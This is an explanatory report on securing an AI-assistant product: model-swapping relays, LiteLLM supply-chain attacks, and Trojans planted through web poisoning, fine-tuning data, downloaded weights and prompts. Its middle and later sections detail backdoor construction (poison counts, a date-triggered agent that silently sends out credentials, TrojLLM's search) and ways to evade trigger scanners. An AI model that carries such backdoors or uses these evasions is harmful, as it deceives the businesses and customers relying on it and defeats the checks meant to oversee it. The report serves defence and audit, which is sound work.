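An unexpected bill can also have an innocent cause. LiteLLM, which makes open-source relay software that companies can run themselves, reported a bug in July 2026 that stopped some requests from reusing stored input at a discount. Customers' daily spending doubled or tripled for the same usage, although the answers remained correct.

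Other researchers have developed more sensitive tests for swapped models. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, test a model with questions at the edge of its knowledge, where its mistakes are as characteristic as its correct answers. Their test detected all 155 substitutions they tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. On real relays, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that compares the distribution of a relay's answers with the official model's, then estimates which substitute the relay uses and for what share of requests.

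All these tests assume that the relay treats test questions like any other request. A relay that recognises them could send only those to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) also cites work showing that someone can fine-tune a weak model to pass for a stronger one. Tests for swapped models also do not reliably detect edited answers. When Luo and colleagues had the original model polish their tampered answers, a standard statistical test detected a difference in only 54% of runs.

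### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the official model answers 90% of the test questions correctly and the suspected substitute answers 30%. If the relay sends every request to the substitute, a handful of questions will expose it. If it sends only 25% of requests there, its expected score is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%, and the tester has to distinguish 75% from 90%, which takes more questions.

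Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of flagging an honest relay (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one (the power). With *p*₁ as the official score and *p*₂ as the relay's expected score, the number of questions to send to each side is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 follows from the chosen significance and power. For scores of 90% and 75%, this gives 7.85 × 0.2775 / 0.0225, or about 97 questions.

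| Share of requests swapped | Relay's expected score | Questions needed per side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | about 30 |
| 25% | 75% | about 100 |
| 10% | 84% | about 490 |
| 5% | 87% | about 1,800 |

Halving the share of swapped requests roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect the swapping, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the scores. A relay that swaps one request in 20 can therefore pass most tests that a small company would run, though it also saves much less money by cheating.

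Better questions greatly reduce the number needed. If the official model scored 99% and the substitute 10%, about 100 questions per side would be enough to detect a swap in 10% of requests. But questions that separate closely related models are hard to find. Wu and colleagues simulated partial swaps by mixing answers they had already collected. When the older Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Opus 5 in 10% of requests, their test detected the swap 94% of the time. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, replaced Astra in 25% of requests, the test detected it only 4% of the time. Both rates are probably optimistic, since the researchers had used Haiku and Luna to select the questions.

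The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking 20 questions five times each gives less information than asking 100 different questions, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

### Running the relay yourself

A company can avoid outside relay operators by running relay software on its own servers, but then it has to trust the software. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, one such relay program, twice in 2026.

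On March 24, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the upload followed the leak of an access token through Trivy, a security scanner. The malicious versions collected passwords and cloud keys from the computers that installed them and sent this data to the attackers. Users downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them. PyPI reports that the exposure lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes.

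The accounts from PyPI and LiteLLM point to stolen credentials as the cause of the attack. Some other reports, including Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, attribute it to dependency confusion, in which an attacker tricks a build system into fetching the wrong package. The difference matters to an integrator because the malicious code came under the correct name from the correct place. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the software, was not affected because it used fixed versions.

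The second attack, on October 21, also reached the Docker images. LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, so checking the signature would not have exposed it. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in a public code repository in May. The company noticed at the time and removed the file but did not revoke the key, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

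A short delay before installing new releases would have protected users from both attacks on PyPI, because both malicious releases were gone within about three hours. PyPI recommends setting the installer to refuse any version less than, for example, three days old, and using lock files that record a checksum for every package. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the delay. In August, according to Crosley, LiteLLM fixed a flaw that let any authenticated user of a company's relay make the relay send the company's provider keys to an address the user chose.

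### What each remedy leaves open

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with the provider | Misconduct by a relay | Misconduct or mistakes by the provider |
| Checks in the integrator's own code | Tool calls outside set limits | Altered calls within the limits, edited text, copied secrets, swapped models, false bills |
| Answers signed by the provider | Altered, forged or replayed tool calls | Edited text, false bills, and copied secrets unless the message is also encrypted |
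| Relay on attested hardware | Reading or changing messages at the relay | Misconduct by the provider, attacks on the hardware, false bills |

A direct contract is the best choice for a small shop with one assistant, unless the shop needs something that only a relay offers. The shop can still use the matched questions to notice when the provider changes the model. None of the four remedies would reveal a Trojan in the model itself, because genuine answers from a compromised model pass every check.

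If the shop has to use a relay, it should at least check tool calls in its own code before acting on them. Liu and colleagues tested a check for coding agents that blocked downloads from unapproved sites and installations of unapproved packages. It stopped all 1,000 attacks in their synthetic test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the check and hosted the malicious file on an approved site got past it every time. Similarly, the shop's $200 limit would stop a relay from issuing a $5,000 refund but not from raising a $38 refund to $180.

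The shop could detect that change if the provider signed its answers. In Luo and colleagues' scheme, a gateway at the provider signs a digest of each tool call together with the request that led to it. A small program beside the product recomputes the digest and rejects the call if anything differs. The program must be set in advance to require this provider's signature, since a relay could otherwise remove it undetected. In tests, the scheme rejected every tampered response and no unaltered ones, and added almost no delay.

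The signature does not cover ordinary text, because relays often reformat messages for legitimate reasons, which would invalidate a signature over the whole message. A dishonest relay could still rewrite the assistant's reply to tell a customer to pay a fee on another website. Availability is a bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls in April 2026, and the ordinary relay services Wu and colleagues tested in October did not support signatures either.

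Attested hardware works without the provider's help. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the part of a relay that handles messages inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware signs a statement identifying the exact code running there. The customer's software checks this statement against a published, audited version of the code before sending anything. The relay adds about six milliseconds per request.

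The relay operator still chooses the provider account and bills the customer, but the provider's usage figures reach the customer unaltered, so the customer can check the bill against them. The design assumes an honest provider and does not protect against attacks that extract data from the processor through physical or timing effects. It also works only if the relay operator installs it, which dishonest operators have the least reason to do.

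### When the integrator is dishonest

The integrator poses the same problem for someone judging another company's product. It sits between users and the model, like the adversary Debar and colleagues considered, so it can do everything a relay can. A dishonest integrator could advertise a leading model but use a cheaper one, or secretly instruct the assistant to recommend whichever product earns the highest commission.

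Comparison with the official API works less well for a product built on the model, because even an honest integrator adds a system prompt and retrieved text that change the answers. A provider's signature would not be enough either, because it covers the request the integrator sent, which users cannot see in full. A business customer can instead ask for the right to inspect the full context of sample conversations and the provider's usage records, which should show which model the integrator paid for.

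## Checking a model for Trojans planted during training

Even if the kitchen shop receives exactly the model it pays for, someone may have planted a Trojan in it before the shop used it. Ordinary quality tests will almost certainly miss the Trojan. Better checks exist, but the strongest require access to the model's weights, and researchers have found ways to evade several of them.

### How poisoned text becomes a Trojan

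During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that came next slightly more likely in that context. Suppose an attacker publishes documents in which the same odd sentence always follows a rare string. Training on each one makes the sentence a little more likely after the string. Ordinary documents do not contain the string, so they do little to undo the change, and the model's behaviour on ordinary text stays almost the same.

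This is also why an accuracy test misses the Trojan. If the trigger occurs in one natural input in a million, a test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it, and one odd answer would barely change the score.

A Trojan can work through components that the model also uses for ordinary text, so a detector that looks for unusual internal activity could miss it. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had planted a harmless Trojan during training. Three Latin words made the models switch from English to French or German. In the version with 8 billion parameters, the researchers identified the ten attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that mattered most to the French trigger. Five of them were also among the ten that mattered most to ordinary French.

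### Poisoned web pages

Providers first train their models on huge collections of web text, a stage called pretraining, and anyone can publish a web page. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in its prompt. Each one contained the start of an ordinary document, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

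The Trojan worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. A second experiment used a Trojan that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

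A Trojan that makes a model output gibberish could disrupt a product, but it would not make the product issue a refund. Souly and colleagues also measured these Trojans in models that had not gone through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching Trojan.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a far more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker could change the script at any time. The researchers followed the payload through the whole training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to turn each model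 into an agent that writes commands for a computer, in three post-training stages: example conversations, safety preferences, and practice on command-line tasks with automatic scoring.

The researchers tested two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some companies' computers. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix, rather than imitating conversations with an agent.

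| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary path, one try | Ordinary path, within 32 tries | Rare string, one try | Rare string, within 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

*Attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs, in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.*

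The 32-try figures are relevant to an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly, while the single-try figures show the effect of one encounter. If every try with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of producing the payload, about 44% of prompts would produce it within 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The successes were evidently concentrated in some vulnerable prompts, and many others were hardly vulnerable at all.

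Ordinary tests did not reveal the Trojan. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they chose the right command name in 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and wrote the exact expected command in 11.5%, compared with 11.9%. They never produced the payload on the standard command-line test, which contained no triggers. The ordinary path also worked as a trigger within paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents, so the models had learned the general pattern.

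Testing the model before post-training would have been misleading. At that stage, the ordinary path produced the payload within 32 tries for 30.2% of prompts on average, and for only 1.3% in one of the three runs. The first round of clean post-training raised the average to 92.0%, probably because it taught the model the conversation format in which it could act on the planted rule.

### Do these results apply to commercial models?

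The three models were trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the rise in success with model size suggests that larger models learn such a rule more easily. But commercial models also train on much more text, and it is unclear whether an attacker would have to increase the poison in proportion. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 50 million documents like those Hu and colleagues used if the share of poison matters, or perhaps 500,000 if only the number of poisoned documents matters.

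Hu and colleagues' smaller experiments do not settle this. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded within 32 tries on 20.8% of prompts for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on 2.5 times as much text. This looks like dilution, but each figure comes from a single training run, and results varied widely between runs. With 250 documents, which had been enough to produce gibberish, all five runs with this payload had a success rate of zero. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model still produced the command for 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries, and in 0.07% of single tries.

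The researchers also added their documents to a web collection that its makers had already filtered, so the experiment didn't test whether filtering would remove them. Poisoned documents written in ordinary prose are hard to filter out, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. But a provider that looked for repetition might notice half a million documents with the same address beside a download command. Many providers now add extra training on high-quality text after pretraining, and the effect of this is unknown.

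The experiment is strong evidence that clean post-training does not reliably remove a Trojan, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could plant one in a leading commercial model. The kitchen shop also has some protection because its assistant runs no commands. To issue refunds, a Trojan would have to produce tool calls in the shop's own format, which someone poisoning the web years earlier would not know.

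### Downloaded weights

Planting a Trojan is much easier for someone who uploads a finished model, because they control the training and can test the Trojan before release. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two dangers in a downloaded model. The files can contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as a program loads the model, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. The weights can also contain a Trojan, which requires different checks.

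*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an experiment called SilentCall, in which agents behaved correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. After that, they added a second tool call to the legitimate one to send out login credentials. They did so in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in the visible reply. A company that tested such a model before the chosen year could find nothing wrong, then lose its credentials if it was still using the model when that year arrived.

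### Customer data sent for fine-tuning

The integrator can also accidentally plant a Trojan by fine-tuning a model on poisoned data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with public weights, on data in which harmful requests received refusals unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The researchers ran some of the same experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning API, as an integrator would.

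Suppose the kitchen shop fine-tunes its assistant on 10,000 past support conversations. Over a year, a fraudster buys 40 cheap items that really arrive damaged, and puts the word "heron" in every complaint. Staff correctly grant each refund, so the training data now contains 40 conversations in which a complaint containing "heron" is followed by a refund. Souly and colleagues controlled both the requests and the answers in their poisoned examples, so their results do not show whether 40 legitimate refunds would be enough.

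The shop can search this data itself, which it can't do with the provider's web data. For every word or phrase, it can compare how often conversations with and without it end in a refund. If 30% of all conversations end in a refund, 40 refunds in 40 conversations containing the same phrase is not a coincidence. The word "cracked" will also rank high, because customers who receive cracked goods are often due a refund. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about film reviews, where "magnificent" naturally pushes a model towards a positive verdict, so a search for Trojans has to set such words aside. Someone at the shop therefore has to read through the high-ranking words and work out why each one ranks high.

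### Checks that need the weights

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's scanner for Trojans. Models memorise some of their training text, and models with Trojans tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this by giving the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and letting it continue under 510 settings. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples with the trigger.

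The scanner then collects recurring strings and tests each one by placing it before generic prompts. If the string is a real trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes more predictable and differs sharply from its output without the string. The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because fragments often work too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the payload about half the time.

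BAIT, an earlier scanner, looks for the payload. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it makes the model begin its answers to ordinary prompts with a chosen token, examines how the model continues, and repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. The continuation normally depends on the prompt, but if the chosen token is the first one of a planted payload, the model tends to complete the payload whatever the prompt was. BAIT uses the probabilities of the output tokens, so a tester can sometimes run it on a rented model whose API provides them.

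If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, an auditor can also examine what the fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Many tokens score high after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each score with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

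In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of examining a model before and after fine-tuning. Some methods compare weights, and others compare internal activity or output probabilities on ordinary text. Each produces ranked lists of words that should hint at what changed. If someone has trained a model to talk about whales when it sees a secret cue, "whale" should appear near the top of these lists.

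The error rates for Microsoft's scanner in the table below come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and BAIT's main result comes from the summary in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026).

| Check | Models tested | Trojans found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with a fixed payload | 0 of 13 clean models |
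| BAIT | 153 models of 8 designs | A poisoned model outscored a clean one about 98% of the time (ROC-AUC 0.98) | Depend on the threshold |
| Khilar's reading of weights | Two designs, both under 1 billion parameters | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, after adjusting for different training settings |
| Best weight comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues | One model with 4 billion parameters | A telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No rate, because the method ranks words and does not give a verdict |

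These results come from small samples. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The score that Petrowitsch and colleagues use also requires the planted word, which a real auditor would not know. They trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be effects that also appeared in the controls.

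### How attackers evade these checks

Trojans with fixed payloads are the easiest to find. Microsoft's scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models whose payload was insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. BAIT has the same weakness because it searches for one repeated output. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), BAIT classified a poisoned Llama 2 model as clean because the model was trained to comply with any harmful request that came with the trigger.

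Triggers need not be strings. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the input, and BAIT missed it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a Trojan that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the Trojan. This tested only the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the full scanner with its 510 settings, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning leak much less often. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew the payload in advance.

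An attacker who knows which check to expect can design the Trojan to evade it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one way to evade the BAIT scanner requires changing a large share of the training examples. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes an easier method, which plants a decoy for the scanner to find. The decoy cut BAIT's recovery of the true payload from 91% to 32%, while average attack success fell by at most 3.4 percentage points on any of the four models.

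Khilar attacked his own method in two ways. In the first, the attacker leaves the early layers untouched during fine-tuning, then adds random noise or changes copied from a clean model so that the layers appear to have been trained. Recovery fell to 0 of 16 with either, and the noise did not damage the Trojan. In the second, the attacker adds the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty. Recovery fell from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 at every penalty strength tested, and the Trojan still worked every time.

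Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker can defeat comparisons of outputs and internal activity by training a Trojaned model to match the original on ordinary text, though this leaves weight comparisons largely unaffected. They also found that rearranging the model's internal units hides the Trojan from weight comparisons but not from the others. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of comparison, although an attacker could try to combine the two evasions.

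Large models are also harder to check. The US intelligence research agency IARPA began a programme on AI Trojans in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that statistical analysis of weights works best on small models and degrades significantly on large ones. Searching for the trigger was arguably the programme's most successful approach as models grew, but it takes much more computing power.

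### Checks that need only queries

A tester who can only send queries cannot practically try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers of three tokens. Trying them all would take almost 32,000 years at 1,000 queries a second and cost $100 billion at a hundredth of a cent per query. Even methods that used the model's weights to guide the search found about 16% of the triggers in a public competition, roughly as many as random sentences did, according to Khilar.

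A Trojan is easier to find if part of its trigger is enough to activate it. If any single token of the trigger were enough, a tester could try the whole vocabulary in 100,000 queries. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that tolerance of partial triggers differs widely between models, and a tester cannot know in advance how tolerant a particular Trojan is. The tester also has to recognise the payload, which may be a tool call that looks routine.

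Realistic tests are more likely to catch triggers that occur naturally. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 1,000 real requests and activates the payload half the time, about as often as the ordinary path did in the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained. A test with 6,000 realistic requests would then have about a 95% chance of activating the payload at least once. A rare string known only to the attacker would almost certainly not appear in those requests.

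Testers can also vary the conditions that a Trojan might depend on. For the kitchen shop, they could send the same complaint with a date two years ahead, in another language, at five times the length, or under a different customer name. If only one version leads to a refund, they can change one feature at a time until they find the cause. Sampling several answers to each message, with more randomness than usual, may also help. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan*, this could expose SilentCall, as could monitoring its tool calls.

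Other query-only methods try to detect triggers in incoming requests. STRIP mixes each request with pieces of unrelated text. If the first token of the answer barely varies across these mixtures, the request may contain a trigger that overrides the rest of the input. In *MetaBackdoor*, STRIP gave little signal on short inputs because the mixed texts did not reliably reach the length that activates the Trojan. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to explain its reasoning and flags answers that conflict with the explanation. Both methods require extra computation, which adds cost and delay if the product uses them on every request.

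### Removing a Trojan

Further training, the obvious remedy, can fail to remove a Trojan. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted Trojans that made models repeat a hostile sentence or write insecure code when a trigger appeared. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the Trojans survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training even made the Trojans harder to detect.

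Newer results are more encouraging, with an important exception. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models containing up to eight Trojans each. They trained each model to ignore one known trigger, then checked whether the others still worked. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing a trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no effect. They suggest that developers could plant their own Trojans and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

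Trojans that made the model write a fixed sentence were the exception. They mostly survived the removal of the others, with success rates near 100%. The command that Hu and colleagues planted was also a fixed string, so this approach might fail against the payload that currently seems most dangerous.

Developers can also disable parts of the model. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, disabled about 0.1% of the neurons in six models, which kept 97% of their normal performance. This cut the attack success rate by more than 95%, so a Trojan that had worked 80% of the time might then work just under 4% of the time. That is still enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The method searches for triggers that make harmful requests look harmless inside the model, so it might miss a trigger that makes the model approve refunds,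 since a refund request is already harmless.

Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of Trojans an unsolved scientific problem. Current methods can reduce the threat, but the defender cannot be certain that no Trojans remain.

### What no check can rule out

Some Trojans are undetectable in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to add one to any model using digital signatures, which normally prove who sent a message. The altered model checks each input for a hidden signature and produces the payload only if it finds a valid one. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so no feasible number of queries will reveal a difference from the clean model.

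The same work also describes a Trojan that stays hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. This result is narrower because it covers specific learning methods that start from random features, and Khilar notes that the proofs concern networks with two layers. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve, and that the attacker builds the model or controls the randomness in its training. Neither shows that anyone has hidden such a Trojan in a large language model.

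An attacker who can only contribute training text is in a weaker position. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that a Trojan planted through training examples must be learnable from them. A signature check is too hard to learn this way, so the attacker has to use a simpler trigger, which an auditor with the weights could in principle reconstruct. The theoretical limit therefore matters most when the integrator distrusts the producer of the weights, and less when it trusts the producer but worries about poisoned web pages.

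### What to do with each kind of access

The kitchen shop can run extra checks on a model it downloads, but it should weigh that advantage against how trustworthy the model's source is. An established provider has a reputation to lose, while an anonymous uploader may have built the model to carry a Trojan.

If the integrator rents the model:

1. Ask the provider in writing how it screens its training data, whether it scans finished models for triggers and who can change the weights. The answers prove nothing about a particular Trojan, but only the provider can run most of the stronger checks.
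2. Fix the model version if the provider allows it. Otherwise the test results may describe a model that is no longer in use.
3. Send several thousand realistic requests and vary the date, language, length and names. Record every tool call as well as the replies.
4. Before fine-tuning, look for words that predict an action suspiciously well, and find out who wrote the conversations that contain them. Run the same tests on the model before and after fine-tuning.
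5. If an unexplained action recurs, stop using that version and report it to the provider. If nothing turns up, still limit what the model can do on its own, because a secret trigger would probably have escaped these tests.

If the integrator holds the weights:

1. Download the model from its original developer, compare the files with the published checksums and scan them for malware before loading them.
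2. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, obtain the original and compare both the weights and the outputs.
3. Run a trigger scanner and try out every candidate it returns. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a Trojan, and the scanner finds 88% of Trojans but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. More than 90% of its alarms would then be false, but trying the candidate on a few dozen prompts should expose most of them.
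4. If a trigger works, discard the model, even if the cause may be innocent. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop similar weaknesses by learning misleading shortcuts from clean data, and attackers can exploit those too. Go back to a trusted original and repeat the fine-tuning with checked data, since no current method can guarantee a complete repair.
5. If no trigger turns up, run the renter's behavioural tests as well, and repeat all the checks whenever the weights change.

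## Checking prompts, templates and add-ons for planted behaviour

The text sent with every request can contain a Trojan even if the model's weights are clean. This text acts like an extension of the weights, but a scan of the weights would not find anything planted in it. The kitchen shop can usually read and replace the text, but checking it is difficult because it now comes from many sources, including shared prompts, descriptions of third-party tools and small programs that come with downloaded models.

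### How TrojLLM builds a Trojan prompt

In 2023, Xue and colleagues showed that an attacker with only black-box access to a model and 16 labelled examples per category could build a Trojan prompt for classifying sentences. The attacker could then upload the prompt to a prompt-sharing site, where developers can copy it.

The attacker looks for the prompt *p* and trigger *τ* that maximise

Σ *R*(*f*(*p*, *x*), *y*) + Σ *R*(*f*(*p*, *x* + *τ*), *y*′)

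where *x* is a sentence, *y* its correct label and *y*′ the label the attacker wants. The function *f* is the model's answer, and *R* is a reward for how well that answer matches the label. The first sum therefore rewards correct answers on clean sentences, and the second rewards the attacker's label on sentences with the trigger.

Searching for the prompt and the trigger at the same time works badly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a four-token prompt and a one-token trigger allow about 3 × 10²³ combinations, and the API provides no information about which direction to search in. The two goals, accuracy on clean text and attack success, also conflict. For example, a prompt that makes the model call every review positive earns the full attack reward but gets every negative review wrong. A joint search on film reviews with RoBERTa-large reached 76.1% clean accuracy and an attack success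 rate of only 52.9%.

Their method, TrojLLM, splits the search into three stages:

1. Find a good prompt. A small language model proposes prompts one token at a time, and the attacker tests each prompt through the API. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely.
2. Keep that prompt fixed and search for a trigger in the same way. This cannot reduce clean accuracy, because clean sentences do not contain the trigger and the prompt stays the same.
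3. Extend the prompt step by step with new tokens, rewarding both clean accuracy and attack success. The original tokens stay in place because changing even one token of such a short prompt can ruin both.

The reward depends on the margin *d*, which is the probability of the wanted label minus the highest probability of any other label. The reward is 200 × *d* if the wanted label is the most probable and 180 × *d* if it is not. For example, with two labels, a 70% probability for the wanted label gives a margin of 0.4 and a reward of 80, while a 40% probability gives a margin of −0.2 and a reward of −36. A near miss earns a higher reward than a clear miss, which helps guide the search. In the third stage, *d* is the sum of the margins for a clean sentence and a sentence with the trigger.

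Some APIs return only the label. The attacker can then assign the returned label a probability of 100% and all others 0%. Across four models, this reduced average attack success only from 94.9% to 93.7%.

### What the TrojLLM results show

Xue and colleagues ran the full method on five datasets with two models, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large. The tasks were judging film reviews (two datasets), judging customer reviews, separating subjective from objective sentences, and sorting news by topic. Clean accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 93.7%, and attack success ranged from 95.2% to 98.8%. They tested the other six models on only one of the film review datasets.

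| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 82.0% | 99.0% |
| DeBERTa-large | 80.9% | 98.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-2-large | 89.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-J | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 | 90.4% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3 (GPT-3.5 in the abstract) | 83.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4 | 87.9% | 96.8% |

*Results on film reviews with one-token triggers, from the experiments by Xue and colleagues.*

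Much of this success comes from the trigger rather than the altered prompt. On film reviews with RoBERTa-large, the attack worked 93.7% of the time after the second stage, before the attacker had added anything to the prompt. The trigger was "great", which is also the word this model outputs to label a review as positive, so adding it to a negative review could mislead a classifier that nobody had tampered with.

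The altered prompt mattered more in other tasks. On news topics, a two-token trigger worked 70.3% of the time with the original prompt and 94.4% of the time after the attacker added two tokens to that prompt. The effect was clearest when GPT-2-xl rewrote text in a different style. The trigger cut the style score from 65.5 to 32.5 with a Trojan prompt but only from 67.2 to 66.8 with a clean one, so the prompt caused nearly all of the damage.

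Xue and colleagues also propose a defence based on removing tokens from a prompt. This should sharply reduce the accuracy of a clean prompt but have little effect on a Trojan prompt, because the attacker's extra tokens don't improve accuracy on clean inputs. A defender who finds a suspicious prompt would keep trimming it until accuracy falls. They give no detection or false-alarm rates for this test, and it is poorly suited to modern system prompts. If the kitchen shop deleted its prompt's sentence on gift wrapping, refund decisions would stay the same, so the test could wrongly flag a harmless sentence.

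The attack is also dated. The prompts were about four tokens long and looked like words run together, which would stand out in a system prompt written in ordinary English. The tests used models from 2023 or earlier, and most of the tasks had only two possible answers. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the results. Later attackers hardly need to search for such prompts, because newer models follow plain instructions well. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) demonstrates an attack that puts the hidden rule directly into the instructions of a customised chatbot. The trigger can be a word, a sentence structure or a topic, and the last two are harder to find by searching the prompt for odd words.

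### Poisoned system prompts

*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) describes how an attacker might get such instructions into a product. The attacker could exploit a flaw in the application or one of its software libraries, or intercept the connection to the model. They could also publish an application or library that already contains the poisoned prompt and wait for people to install it.

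Their definition covers any replacement prompt that changes the answers to at least some user messages, which would include an honest correction. Someone checking a prompt therefore has to judge whether an edit serves the product's purpose, not just whether it changes the answers.

The simplest of the four strategies Guo and Cai distinguish is to add an explicit instruction, such as one to lower every score by 0.3. The attacker can also plant wrong answers among the examples that show the model how to do its task. If the conversation continues, a few messages from the attacker can then spread the error to inputs unlike any of the planted examples.

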